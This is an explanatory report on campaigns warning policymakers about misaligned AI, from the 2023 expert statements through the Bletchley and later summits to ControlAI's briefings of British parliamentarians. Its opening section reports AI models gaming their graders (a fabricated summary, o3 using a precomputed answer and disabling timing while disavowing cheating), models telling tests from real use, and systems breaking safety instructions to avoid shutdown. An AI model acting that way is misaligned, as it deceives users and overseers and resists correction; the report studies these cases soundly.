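# Warning Policymakers about Misaligned AI: What Has Been Tried and What It Has Achieved

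## What the warning says and how its effects can be judged

Since 2023, scientists, campaign groups and employees of AI companies have tried to convince policymakers that advanced AI systems may come to act against the intentions of the people who build and use them, and that people may then be unable to stop these systems. "Policymakers" here means legislators, ministers, senior officials, legislative aides and diplomats. Some also give the warning in its strongest form, extinction risk, which is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Judging whether these efforts have worked requires being clear about what the warning claims and what would count as success.

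### From an invented summary to loss of control

Suppose an AI model is given a batch of small jobs, each with its instructions in a separate file. One job is to summarise an article, but the file is empty. The model is told that a simple program will mark the work, checking only whether every job has an answer in the right format. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave this task to a range of leading models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, opened the marking program, and then submitted a summary of an article that did not exist. The answer met the stated test but was useless to anyone who wanted a summary.

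This is a small case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, but the measure only approximates what they want. Where the two differ, training can reward the wrong behaviour, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. Every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested did this at least some of the time in most of their eight settings, one of which let a sales agent meet its quota by logging an invalid sale. Explicit instructions against exploiting the task lowered the rate but did not eliminate it. They also compared four pairs of models before and after training that uses rewards to improve reasoning. In every pair, the later version gamed its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170%.

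*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the older textbook case, in which OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program never finished the race. It went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points. Ignorance could explain this behaviour, since the program had no concept of a race, but it does not fit the newer cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 for a fast piece of code. o3's code looked up the answer the grader had already computed and disabled part of the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

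Nobody dies of a made-up summary, and METR's staff called the cheating they saw relatively benign because it was easy to spot. The warning concerns what happens when much more capable systems have the same defect. Hadshar sets out the argument in four steps:

1. Some AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous on a large scale.
2. Some of those systems have goals that conflict with human goals.
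3. Some of the misaligned systems seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. A system that someone has switched off achieves nothing, so resistance to shutdown can arise without anyone having designed a survival instinct.
4. The power-seeking succeeds, and humanity permanently loses its say over the future.

The fourth step is an extreme form of loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Many versions of the argument assume superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, since people could probably catch and contain something weaker. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates how catastrophe could follow with the example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more drug trials.

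The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument relies on its third step far more than its defenders have justified. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he grants that power is useful for many goals. So is money, but most people still do not rob banks, because they also care about other things. The argument works only if AI systems are so indifferent to everything else that they would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve their goals, and examples with boats and keys do not show that such systems are likely. Thorstad put Russell's cancer case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which rejected the tumour plan and gave sensible moral reasons.

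METR's results weaken that last piece of evidence. In its tests, models also disavowed cheating when asked about it, and then cheated. A model's good answer about ethics is therefore poor evidence of what it will do on a task. But Thorstad's main point still holds: faking a benchmark is a long way from seizing power, and no experiment so far has shown that one leads to the other.

Official assessments take a middle position. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It added that a system would also need a tendency to use its capabilities against human control, and that people would have to deploy it somewhere with enough access to do harm. In July, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International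 Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty scientists, stated that there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would not violate instructions. It noted that some systems had already broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down.

The terms are still loosely defined, which matters to anyone drafting laws. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, found definitions of loss of control that ranged from recoverable accidents to human extinction. One US Senate bill they quote includes any scenario in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that covers the invented summary. Stix and colleagues worry that such broad definitions invite false alarms, and that policymakers will then dismiss serious cases too.

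### Other warnings that policymakers hear at the same time

A minister's briefing on "AI risk" is seldom about misalignment alone. The UN panel's summary covers deepfakes, chatbots linked to deaths, cyberattacks and the control of autonomous systems within about a page, and turns to jobs soon after. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Loss of control is a malfunction, and it could begin even when the company and the customer both mean well. Job losses are a systemic risk and can occur even when AI works as its makers intended. The 2025 edition of their report also included bias, meaning systematically unfair treatment of some groups, but the 2026 edition left it out.

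The categories of AI risk overlap somewhat. For example, one health-care algorithm used the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for illness, and so rated Black patients as less sick than they were. Hadshar counts this as specification gaming, which makes it a case of both bias and misalignment. The remedies mostly differ, however. Checking who may use a model helps a good deal against terrorists but does nothing about a model with the wrong goals. So when a politician calls for action on AI risk, that is evidence that the misalignment warning got through only if the politician mentions control, or something close to it.

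### Who gives the warning, and who disputes it

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI researchers, argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Yann LeCun, a researcher of similar standing, puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two assessments are less independent of each other than they appear.

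In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) started from those two figures and surveyed 111 AI experts. Their answers clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, so a policymaker can find a credentialed expert on either side. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so a fair number must have agreed with both. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the safety literature. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

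Little of this reached governments before 2023. In 2016 the White House science office held a workshop on safety and control and asked the public for comments on AI. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, a research institute devoted to AI alignment, collects some of the replies. MIRI itself wrote about aligning very capable systems, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed research on reward hacking and on systems that accept interruption. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence replied that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and high-school debate clubs. The administration's view was closer to the sceptics'. It concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", but that research on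 longer-term capabilities deserved funding.

Five years later, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* gave about two pages to AI risk, safety and long-term development. The government wrote that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI seriously, and asked one of its offices to coordinate an assessment.

### The channels

Since then the warning has travelled by at least eight routes.

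- In expert statements, well-known researchers sign a short public text, as hundreds did on extinction risk in May 2023.
- In private briefings, a campaigner explains the danger to a legislator or an aide and usually ends with an ask, which is a specific act such as signing a statement or backing a bill.
- Witnesses give testimony to a committee, whose members can question them on the record.
- Scientific assessments come from panels with a government mandate, whose members summarise evidence and refrain from recommending policies.
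- Constituents write letters to tell their own representative that they are worried.
- Some organisations train or fund specialists who then take staff jobs in ministries, agencies and legislators' offices.
- Company insiders, current or former, tell officials or the press what they have seen at work.
- Diplomacy carries the warning between states, sometimes with scientists going first: at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, Stix and colleagues note, experts signed a joint statement that described loss of control as a catastrophic risk.

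### The outcome ladder

Groups may report success whether they got a meeting or got a law passed. A six-level scale of outcomes distinguishes these results.

1. Attention: policymakers spend time on the subject, as the White House did with its 2016 workshop.
2. Belief: a policymaker thinks the danger is real, or at least worth watching. Outsiders learn of this only when the person speaks. Barack Obama did in 2016, in an interview that MIRI quotes, saying that general AI was still a long way off but that it was prudent to think about signs of its approach.
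3. Public commitment: a policymaker takes a position on the record, as the British government did in its strategy.
4. Formal act: a debate, an inquiry or a bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal reached this rung in 2025 with a bill that would have the US Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios.
5. Binding rule: California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, must identify and report.
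6. Changed conduct: the companies that build AI, or the agencies that use it, do something differently. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

The example for the top rung is weak, since a plan is only a promise about conduct. A stronger example in the same report is that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies did change their conduct, but they were responding to the danger of misuse, so it would be a mistake to count this as a success for warnings about misalignment.

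These steps do not always happen in order. A legislator can sign a statement as a favour to a colleague without believing it, and a company can change its practices without a law being passed.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Attribution means judging how much of an outcome would not have happened without the advocacy. This is difficult because policymakers read the news, use chatbots and hear from company lobbyists in the same months in which campaigners visit them. Events can also shift opinion without a campaign. According to Field, the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how surveyed AI researchers saw progress towards human-level AI. If it changed the views of specialists, it very likely changed those of members of parliament too.

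Much of the evidence also comes from the groups themselves, which have donors to satisfy and naturally want to think their work matters. MIRI called the outcome of the 2016 exercise "very promising" because it included a recommendation to fund research. To its credit, MIRI also printed the passage saying that the concern should have little impact on policy. A reader who saw only MIRI's judgement would have placed the result too high on the ladder.

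Private influence is even harder to check, because it may leave no record. If an adviser mentions the risk of losing control of AI during a dinner, and a sentence about it appears in a speech three months later, nobody can prove or disprove the connection. This can hide real achievements as easily as it can protect exaggerated claims.

Selection can also distort the apparent effect of meetings, because policymakers who agree to a meeting about AI risk tend to be more open to the message already. In an invented example, a campaign group writes to 200 legislators asking for a meeting. Forty accept, and 20 of them sign the group's statement afterwards. The group can truthfully report that half of the legislators it met signed.

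If 16 of the 20 people who signed were already worried about AI and would have signed had the statement been emailed to them, then the meetings changed the decisions of four people, or 10% of those who came and 2% of those invited. Half of those who came did sign, but that is five times the share the meetings persuaded.

The campaign can still take some credit for the 16 signatories. Without the statement, they would have had nothing to sign, and their worry would have remained a private belief. The group can fairly claim to have turned that worry into a public commitment, but not to have created the worry.

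Comparing the 40 with the 160 who never met the group would not solve the problem. If eight of the 160 signed by email, the signing rates would be 50% for the 40 and 5% for the 160, but most of that gap would reflect who chose to come. A fairer test would brief 20 of the 40 willing legislators, chosen at random, and ask all 40 to sign before briefing the other 20. On the invented numbers, about ten of the first 20 would sign and about eight of the second. Groups that small can easily differ by two signatures by chance, so even a careful campaign might not learn whether its briefings had persuaded anyone.

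## The 2023 expert statements, the Bletchley summit and the International AI Safety Report

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the specialists' warning reached heads of government through two public texts. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted one of them word for word in a speech that October, and a week later he hosted 28 countries at a summit on AI safety. The dates and the participants' own accounts only partly support the conclusion that the government acted because of the experts' warning.

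### A long letter and a short sentence

The earlier text was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories wanted all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

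The signatories argued for the pause mainly by asking whether to let machines flood people's information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop minds that might eventually replace humans, and to "risk loss of control of our civilization". A politician could take the letter seriously because of any one of these concerns. The signatories also called on governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm, among other measures.

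Bengio signed the letter, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. No leading lab paused as the letter had asked, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

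The second text came out on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. The heads of the three leading labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed it, but Meta's leaders did not.

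The sentence doesn't explain how AI might kill everyone, so someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as someone who feared misaligned systems. That vagueness probably helped three competing chief executives agree on it. It has also kept the statement useful. Two years later, the campaign group ControlAI was still showing the list of names to British parliamentarians in private meetings, as its adviser Leticia García Martínez describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. But a politician can quote the sentence without understanding anything about the problem of controlling AI.

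### From Brussels to Downing Street

In April, within weeks of the pause letter, twelve Members of the European Parliament (2023) responded by calling on Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a global summit on very powerful AI. All twelve were working on the EU's AI law, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They disagreed with some of the letter's more alarmist statements but accepted its main point, that the subject needed political attention. This is unusually good evidence of the letter's influence, because the legislators named it in their response. They also proposed the summit more than a month before Sunak took up the idea.

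The British government had meanwhile published a white paper in March, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which briefly treated existential risk as high-impact but low-probability. In April it set up a taskforce on the most capable models, with £100 million in initial funding. At that stage, much of its aim was to build British capability in AI.

On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at Downing Street. According to the joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and the three CEOs agreed to work with the taskforce.

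The extinction statement appeared six days later. Sunak said that week that he wanted people to be reassured, and pointed to his meeting with the chief executives, according to STV News's *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. On 7 June he said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). He announced the summit that same week on a trip to Washington. A few days later he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us", and said that the three labs had promised his government early or priority access to their models.

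ANSA (2023) reported that von der Leyen also cited the sentence in September, in her annual speech to the European Parliament, and called for a global expert panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists. Sunak quoted it in full on 26 October, in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He also said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely", though he told the public not to lose sleep over it. Because he mentioned losing control, the speech is evidence that the misalignment warning itself had reached him. It ranks as a public commitment on the outcome ladder.

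### How far the statements explain the summit

In *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith, Sunak calls the meeting in May the "particular moment that led to the summit". By his account, the three men had come to warn him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and would bring risks that he would have to deal with while in office. He thought about it overnight and told his staff the next morning that world leaders needed a forum for discussing AI.

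TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different account of the meeting. Two people with knowledge of it said the conversation began politely, with talk of opportunities for the British economy, before Sunak surprised his visitors by bringing up the risks. He wanted to know why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

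That describes the extinction statement, which was not yet public. Sunak may have seen an advance copy, since collecting signatures takes time. If so, it influenced a prime minister before the public had read it. Alternatively, the two sources, who spoke to TIME well over a year later, may have merged two memories. The official record mentions existential threats but no declaration, so it is consistent with either explanation. TIME also reports that Sunak invited the three men to a summit that Britain was already planning, which is hard to reconcile with his having had the idea overnight.

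Sunak's memory may also be convenient. He now advises both Anthropic and Microsoft, and he was telling the story to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. His account flatters all of them, because in it AI executives gave a responsible warning and he acted on it the next day.

Matt Clifford, the technology investor who represented Sunak in the preparations, explained the summit to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee without mentioning either statement. In *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train and that 10 to 100 times as much would be invested in the models of 2024. He said that nobody, including their developers, could predict what those models would be able to do, and that Sunak had wanted governments to confer before the models arrived.

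There are also less idealistic explanations. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) quoted observers who saw the summit as an attempt by an unpopular prime minister, with an election approaching, to regain clout for Britain after Brexit and attract technology companies to a weak economy. Joe White, the British technology envoy to the United States, said Sunak chose to focus on existential risk partly to avoid duplicating the work of other forums such as the G7. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, attributes the change of policy to the arrival of ChatGPT.

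The strongest testimony that the pause letter had an effect comes from Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament. He told the same reporters that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the letter, and that until then everyone in Britain "was asleep at the wheel". Tudorache was not a neutral observer, since he had signed the legislators' letter in April and had a low opinion of British policy. But his timeline is consistent with the March white paper, which contained little about extreme risk.

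Britain might well have held an AI summit without either statement, since ChatGPT had alarmed governments everywhere, European legislators had already proposed a summit, and Sunak wanted a role. The statements more plausibly affected the summit's subject. A summit on extreme risks needed respected people who believed in those risks, and by June the statements had given the government a list of them. But the heads of the three labs also made their case to Sunak in person, and they might have persuaded him without either statement.

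### What 28 governments agreed to

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. All 28 countries attending, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. In it they recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but did not mention extinction. They named two sources of this harm, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

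This was a considerable advance for the misalignment warning. The White House had largely set such worries aside in 2016, but 28 governments now included control and alignment in a joint declaration. They took on no binding duties, so the declaration belongs on the third rung of the ladder, public commitment.

Clifford told MPs that in the summer he and his colleagues would probably have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. He listed four further results: the declaration, a scientific report, a testing agreement with nine AI companies, and two more summits. The companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. China took part in the discussions and supported the report, but was not in the session on testing, which Britain limited to countries it had security ties with.

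Sunak says leaving China out altogether would have been easiest. He invited China because, as the other superpower developing AI, it had the same reasons to worry, and he checked with the Biden administration first.

The United States had its own priorities. Two days before the summit, the White House issued an executive order that dealt mostly with bias, jobs and national security. During the summit, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced an American institute for testing AI. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) interpreted the episode as a sign that the US would not let Britain lead. The rivalry did little harm to the cause, since it produced a second testing body.

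Assessments at the time were more favourable than the coverage before the summit. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) reported limited but meaningful progress. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, judged that Sunak could point to some successes, but his *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* also described the technology companies' standing there as rather strange. Tudorache had made the strongest objection before the summit opened, when Sunak had just announced that Britain would not rush to regulate. Tudorache said it made no sense to see a substantial risk "and then you do nothing about it".

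### The institute that tests models

Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. The taskforce had already moved towards safety in June, when the government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth had warned in a widely read newspaper article in April against a race to "God-like AI". According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Institute*, the institute's purpose was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

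It had little leverage over the companies. TIME reports that when Sunak announced "early or priority access" in June 2023, his staff did not yet know what the phrase would mean. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have allowed deeper inspection. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and officials privately conceded that they should never have asked. The two sides agreed on tests through a chat interface, run on the companies' own computers. Some researchers feared that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour, so the companies agreed not to keep logs.

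By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three leading ones before their release. In one of those early tests, of Google's Gemini Ultra, it found no significant risks that were not already known. TIME concluded that the institute had yet to prove that its tests made AI systems safer. The institute often did not publish the results or say whether the company had acted on them.

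Even so, this is the best example of changed conduct to come out of the events of 2023. Before the institute existed, the companies did nearly all such testing themselves, and they had a commercial reason to release their models whatever the tests found. The practice has also outlasted the government that began it. *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic submitted Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, to the institute for evaluation. Such testing remains voluntary. Sunak says he made a point of assuring the labs that the institute was not a regulator, and he passed no AI law.

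The warning about misalignment deserves credit for only part of this. The institute tests whether models might escape the control of their creators, but much of its work concerns biological, chemical and cyber attacks, which are forms of misuse. When Sunak described the testing agreement in 2026, he named cyber, biological and nuclear risks and "other areas of national security interest". He did not list loss of control, though he had spoken of it plainly in October 2023.

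In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a legal commentary published by Opinio Juris, calls the change in British policy a "sharp turn", but the change was smaller for misalignment than the new name suggests. The institute continued to study loss of control, and Kyle spoke about that risk when he announced the change at the Munich Security Conference.

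### The International AI Safety Report

Kyle's source was the report that ministers had commissioned at Bletchley, at first called the "State of the Science" report. Clifford told MPs that the IPCC had inspired it, and that countries would find it easier to act together if they had something close to a shared view of the evidence. Britain provided a small secretariat and persuaded Bengio to take the chair. Bengio was a prestigious choice, but he had signed both of that spring's texts, so a sceptic could fairly say that governments had asked someone who was already warning about AI to assess whether the warnings were justified.

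The process for producing the report limits any one person's influence over it. Independent specialists, most of them academics, write the chapters. An advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies comments on drafts, and outside reviewers check the text, but the writers have the final say. Governments have more control over the IPCC's reports, because they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A country that backs the AI report has therefore agreed to be named as a supporter and nominated an adviser, but need not agree with every finding.

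An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, with 96 contributing experts, followed in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated panel members, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report described broad agreement that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but experts disagreed about the following several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

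The 2026 edition moved slightly towards concern, reporting early signs of those capabilities. It also reported that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. This complicates the British institute's testing, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass and still be unsafe.

Support for the International AI Safety Report had narrowed by the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including Britain and China, but the United States did not. American officials had commented on drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version.

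As a serving minister, Kyle used the report in his Munich speech to state the misalignment warning precisely. In the passage that García Martínez quotes, he cited it for the possibility that risks would come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves". He added that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs. The speech is one of the easiest outcomes in this field to trace, because it cited the report, which came out of the Bletchley summit.

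However, Kyle was more emphatic than the report. The quoted passage leaves out the experts' disagreement about how likely loss of control was. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill when Kyle spoke in Munich.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments were most specific about their concern over control at the second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU named ways a model might evade human oversight, including deception and copying itself without permission. They committed to working out thresholds at which such risks would become severe. China attended but did not sign. When UK AISI reviewed its first year that autumn, it was still working out those thresholds, and it counted ten similar institutes in a new international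 network.

Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. They included Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement, and the Chinese company Zhipu. The promise was voluntary, but it had some effect. The companies' 2025 risk-management documents stem partly from it, and Opinio Juris notes that many of the companies that later sent the OECD their first reports on AI risk were among the 16.

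France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit, and devoted much of it to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. The International AI Safety Report had come out less than two weeks before, but it had little influence on the summit. J. D. Vance, the new American vice-president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

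About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vance objected to international rules that might hold American companies back. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, though some critics suspected that its real motive was to stay close to Washington. The Paris text hardly dealt with misalignment, so neither country was rejecting the warning about it by refusing to sign. The hosts had already given that warning less attention when they set the agenda.

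Sunak partly blames people who care about AI safety. He says some of them used the security agenda to pursue social and economic causes, which made a subject with cross-party support partisan. He adds that the EU's long AI law made others suspect that talk of safety was a cover for regulation. He is probably partly right, but he exempts his own government too easily. Its agenda was broad from the start. Clifford told MPs in 2023 that bias was a safety risk and that the Bletchley agenda had included sessions on discrimination as well as misuse.

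The American election is a simpler explanation. The Biden administration had helped bring about the Bletchley summit, while its successor saw safety talk as a handicap in a race with China. Host countries also had their own interests. France, for example, had a promising AI company in Mistral. The warning may also have lost force over time. Clifford had described late 2023 as the calm before the storm, but by early 2025 the new models had arrived without a catastrophe politicians could point to.

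India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in a developing country, and much of the discussion was about health care, education and agriculture. Sunak attended and praised "its focus rightly on impact", according to The Free Press Journal's *AI can do many things but can't fix Delhi traffic* (2026). Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026) records that he also commended the British institute's testing as a way to build public trust. The United States signed the closing declaration this time. The declaration was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI and contained few demands about controlling it. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

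## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians

In December 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, began writing to ordinary members of Britain's legislatures and asking each of them to take a public position. Few of them knew much about AI. The summits had instead directed the warning at heads of government, and it became a lower priority when the governments changed. ControlAI's campaign has left more records than any other of its kind, although ControlAI and people close to it wrote most of them.

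### How a briefing works

ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it began. García Martínez first looked for members who already had an interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. She switched to emailing members whatever their interests, and more agreed to meet than she had expected. When someone did not reply, she kept writing. She thinks that because members receive so much mail, success often depends on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody got angry with her, and some people thanked her for persisting.

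The briefing takes 45 minutes, usually with two of ControlAI's staff. The adviser opens by reading out the 2023 extinction statement and handing over the list of signatories. If she opened by claiming that AI could kill everyone, the member would ask how, and a stranger from a campaign group lacks the standing to answer convincingly. Members look through the list, and some remark that Bill Gates is on it. She then explains what might be worrying the signatories.

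Her explanation uses a few lines that a member could repeat to a constituent. One is that AI is "grown, not built". Developers train a model on data rather than writing its abilities line by line, and inspecting the result tells them little about how it works. Amodei has said that they understand perhaps 3% of it. She also describes experiments in which Apollo Research found models capable of scheming, and compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety before the public uses them. For members who care about polls, she cites one by YouGov for ControlAI, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She keeps about 80% of the pitch the same in each meeting and uses the rest to try out new material.

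The adviser then asks the parliamentarian to support ControlAI's campaign by adding their name to its statement. Before leaving, the adviser also asks which colleagues might be interested and requests introductions to any who are hard to reach.

### What members knew

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimated that 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks like writing a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones. Parliamentarians also had little help, since an MP typically employs three to five people, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers employ nobody.

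Several of the objections she met had little to do with the technology. Some members thought regulation was hopeless, since governments had not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. One was confident that if a company was building something unacceptably dangerous, "the board will stop it". Others suspected that chief executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. ControlAI answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees of AI companies were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

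A parliamentarian with no settled view and no expert on staff is fairly easy to inform, but the next visitor may change that person's mind back just as easily. Several members said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI. García Martínez knew that parliamentarians do not tell a guest that a meeting was a waste of time, so she looked at what they did afterwards, such as making introductions or offering to sponsor an event. By her count, one in three of those she met signed.

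### What a signature commits a member to

The statement has three short paragraphs. In the first, members note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Someone who thinks those people are wrong could still sign this paragraph, because it only reports what they have said.

The second paragraph begins with praise for specialised AI in science and medicine. Its other sentence makes the strongest claim in the text, using "would" rather than "could" or "might": "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." However, like the 2023 extinction statement, the sentence doesn't explain how the harm would come about, so a member can sign it without having misalignment in mind. The words "misalignment" and "loss of control" do not appear.

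In the third paragraph, signatories call on the country to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto. Labour MPs who sign are therefore asking the government to keep its promise, while Conservatives who sign can point out that it hasn't.

Signing is a public commitment, the third rung of the outcome ladder, but it doesn't commit signatories to a particular bill, a deadline or a ban. It probably matters more as a first step, because ControlAI could later ask signatories for something more demanding, as it did in September 2026.

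### Half of those briefed

In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author posted a comparison of campaigns on the Effective Altruism Forum that includes a full set of figures. By 5 May, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. Among members who did not already support the campaign, 48.5% signed after a briefing. This rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started, so it is a stricter measure than dividing signatures by meetings.

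The 48.5% figure also implies that many signatures did not come from briefings. If the 160 meetings were with 160 different members, briefings led to about 78 of the 125 signatures, which leaves about 47 that came from elsewhere. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, but lgonza estimates that these produced only five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The other signatories may have heard about the statement from colleagues or already agreed with it.

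The share of briefed members who signed rose from one in three to nearly one in two within a year. For the overall share to rise that much, roughly 60% of the members briefed after May 2025 must have signed, unless some of the first 70 signed after that date. ControlAI may have improved its pitch with practice, but later members had also read another year of news about AI and seen a longer list of colleagues who had already signed.

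All these numbers come from ControlAI, and outsiders cannot check the meetings because MPs do not have to disclose them. Nobody withheld the briefing from a random half of the members willing to be briefed, so we don't know how many would have signed without it. The share that the briefings persuaded is therefore probably below 48.5%, possibly well below.

### Eight other campaigns

The paper compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. These included Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began demanding a climate law in 2005, and a group of Conservative MPs who wrote open letters against net-zero policies. The paper concluded that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most resource-efficient found in recent British political history, and that further funding for it would be an excellent investment.

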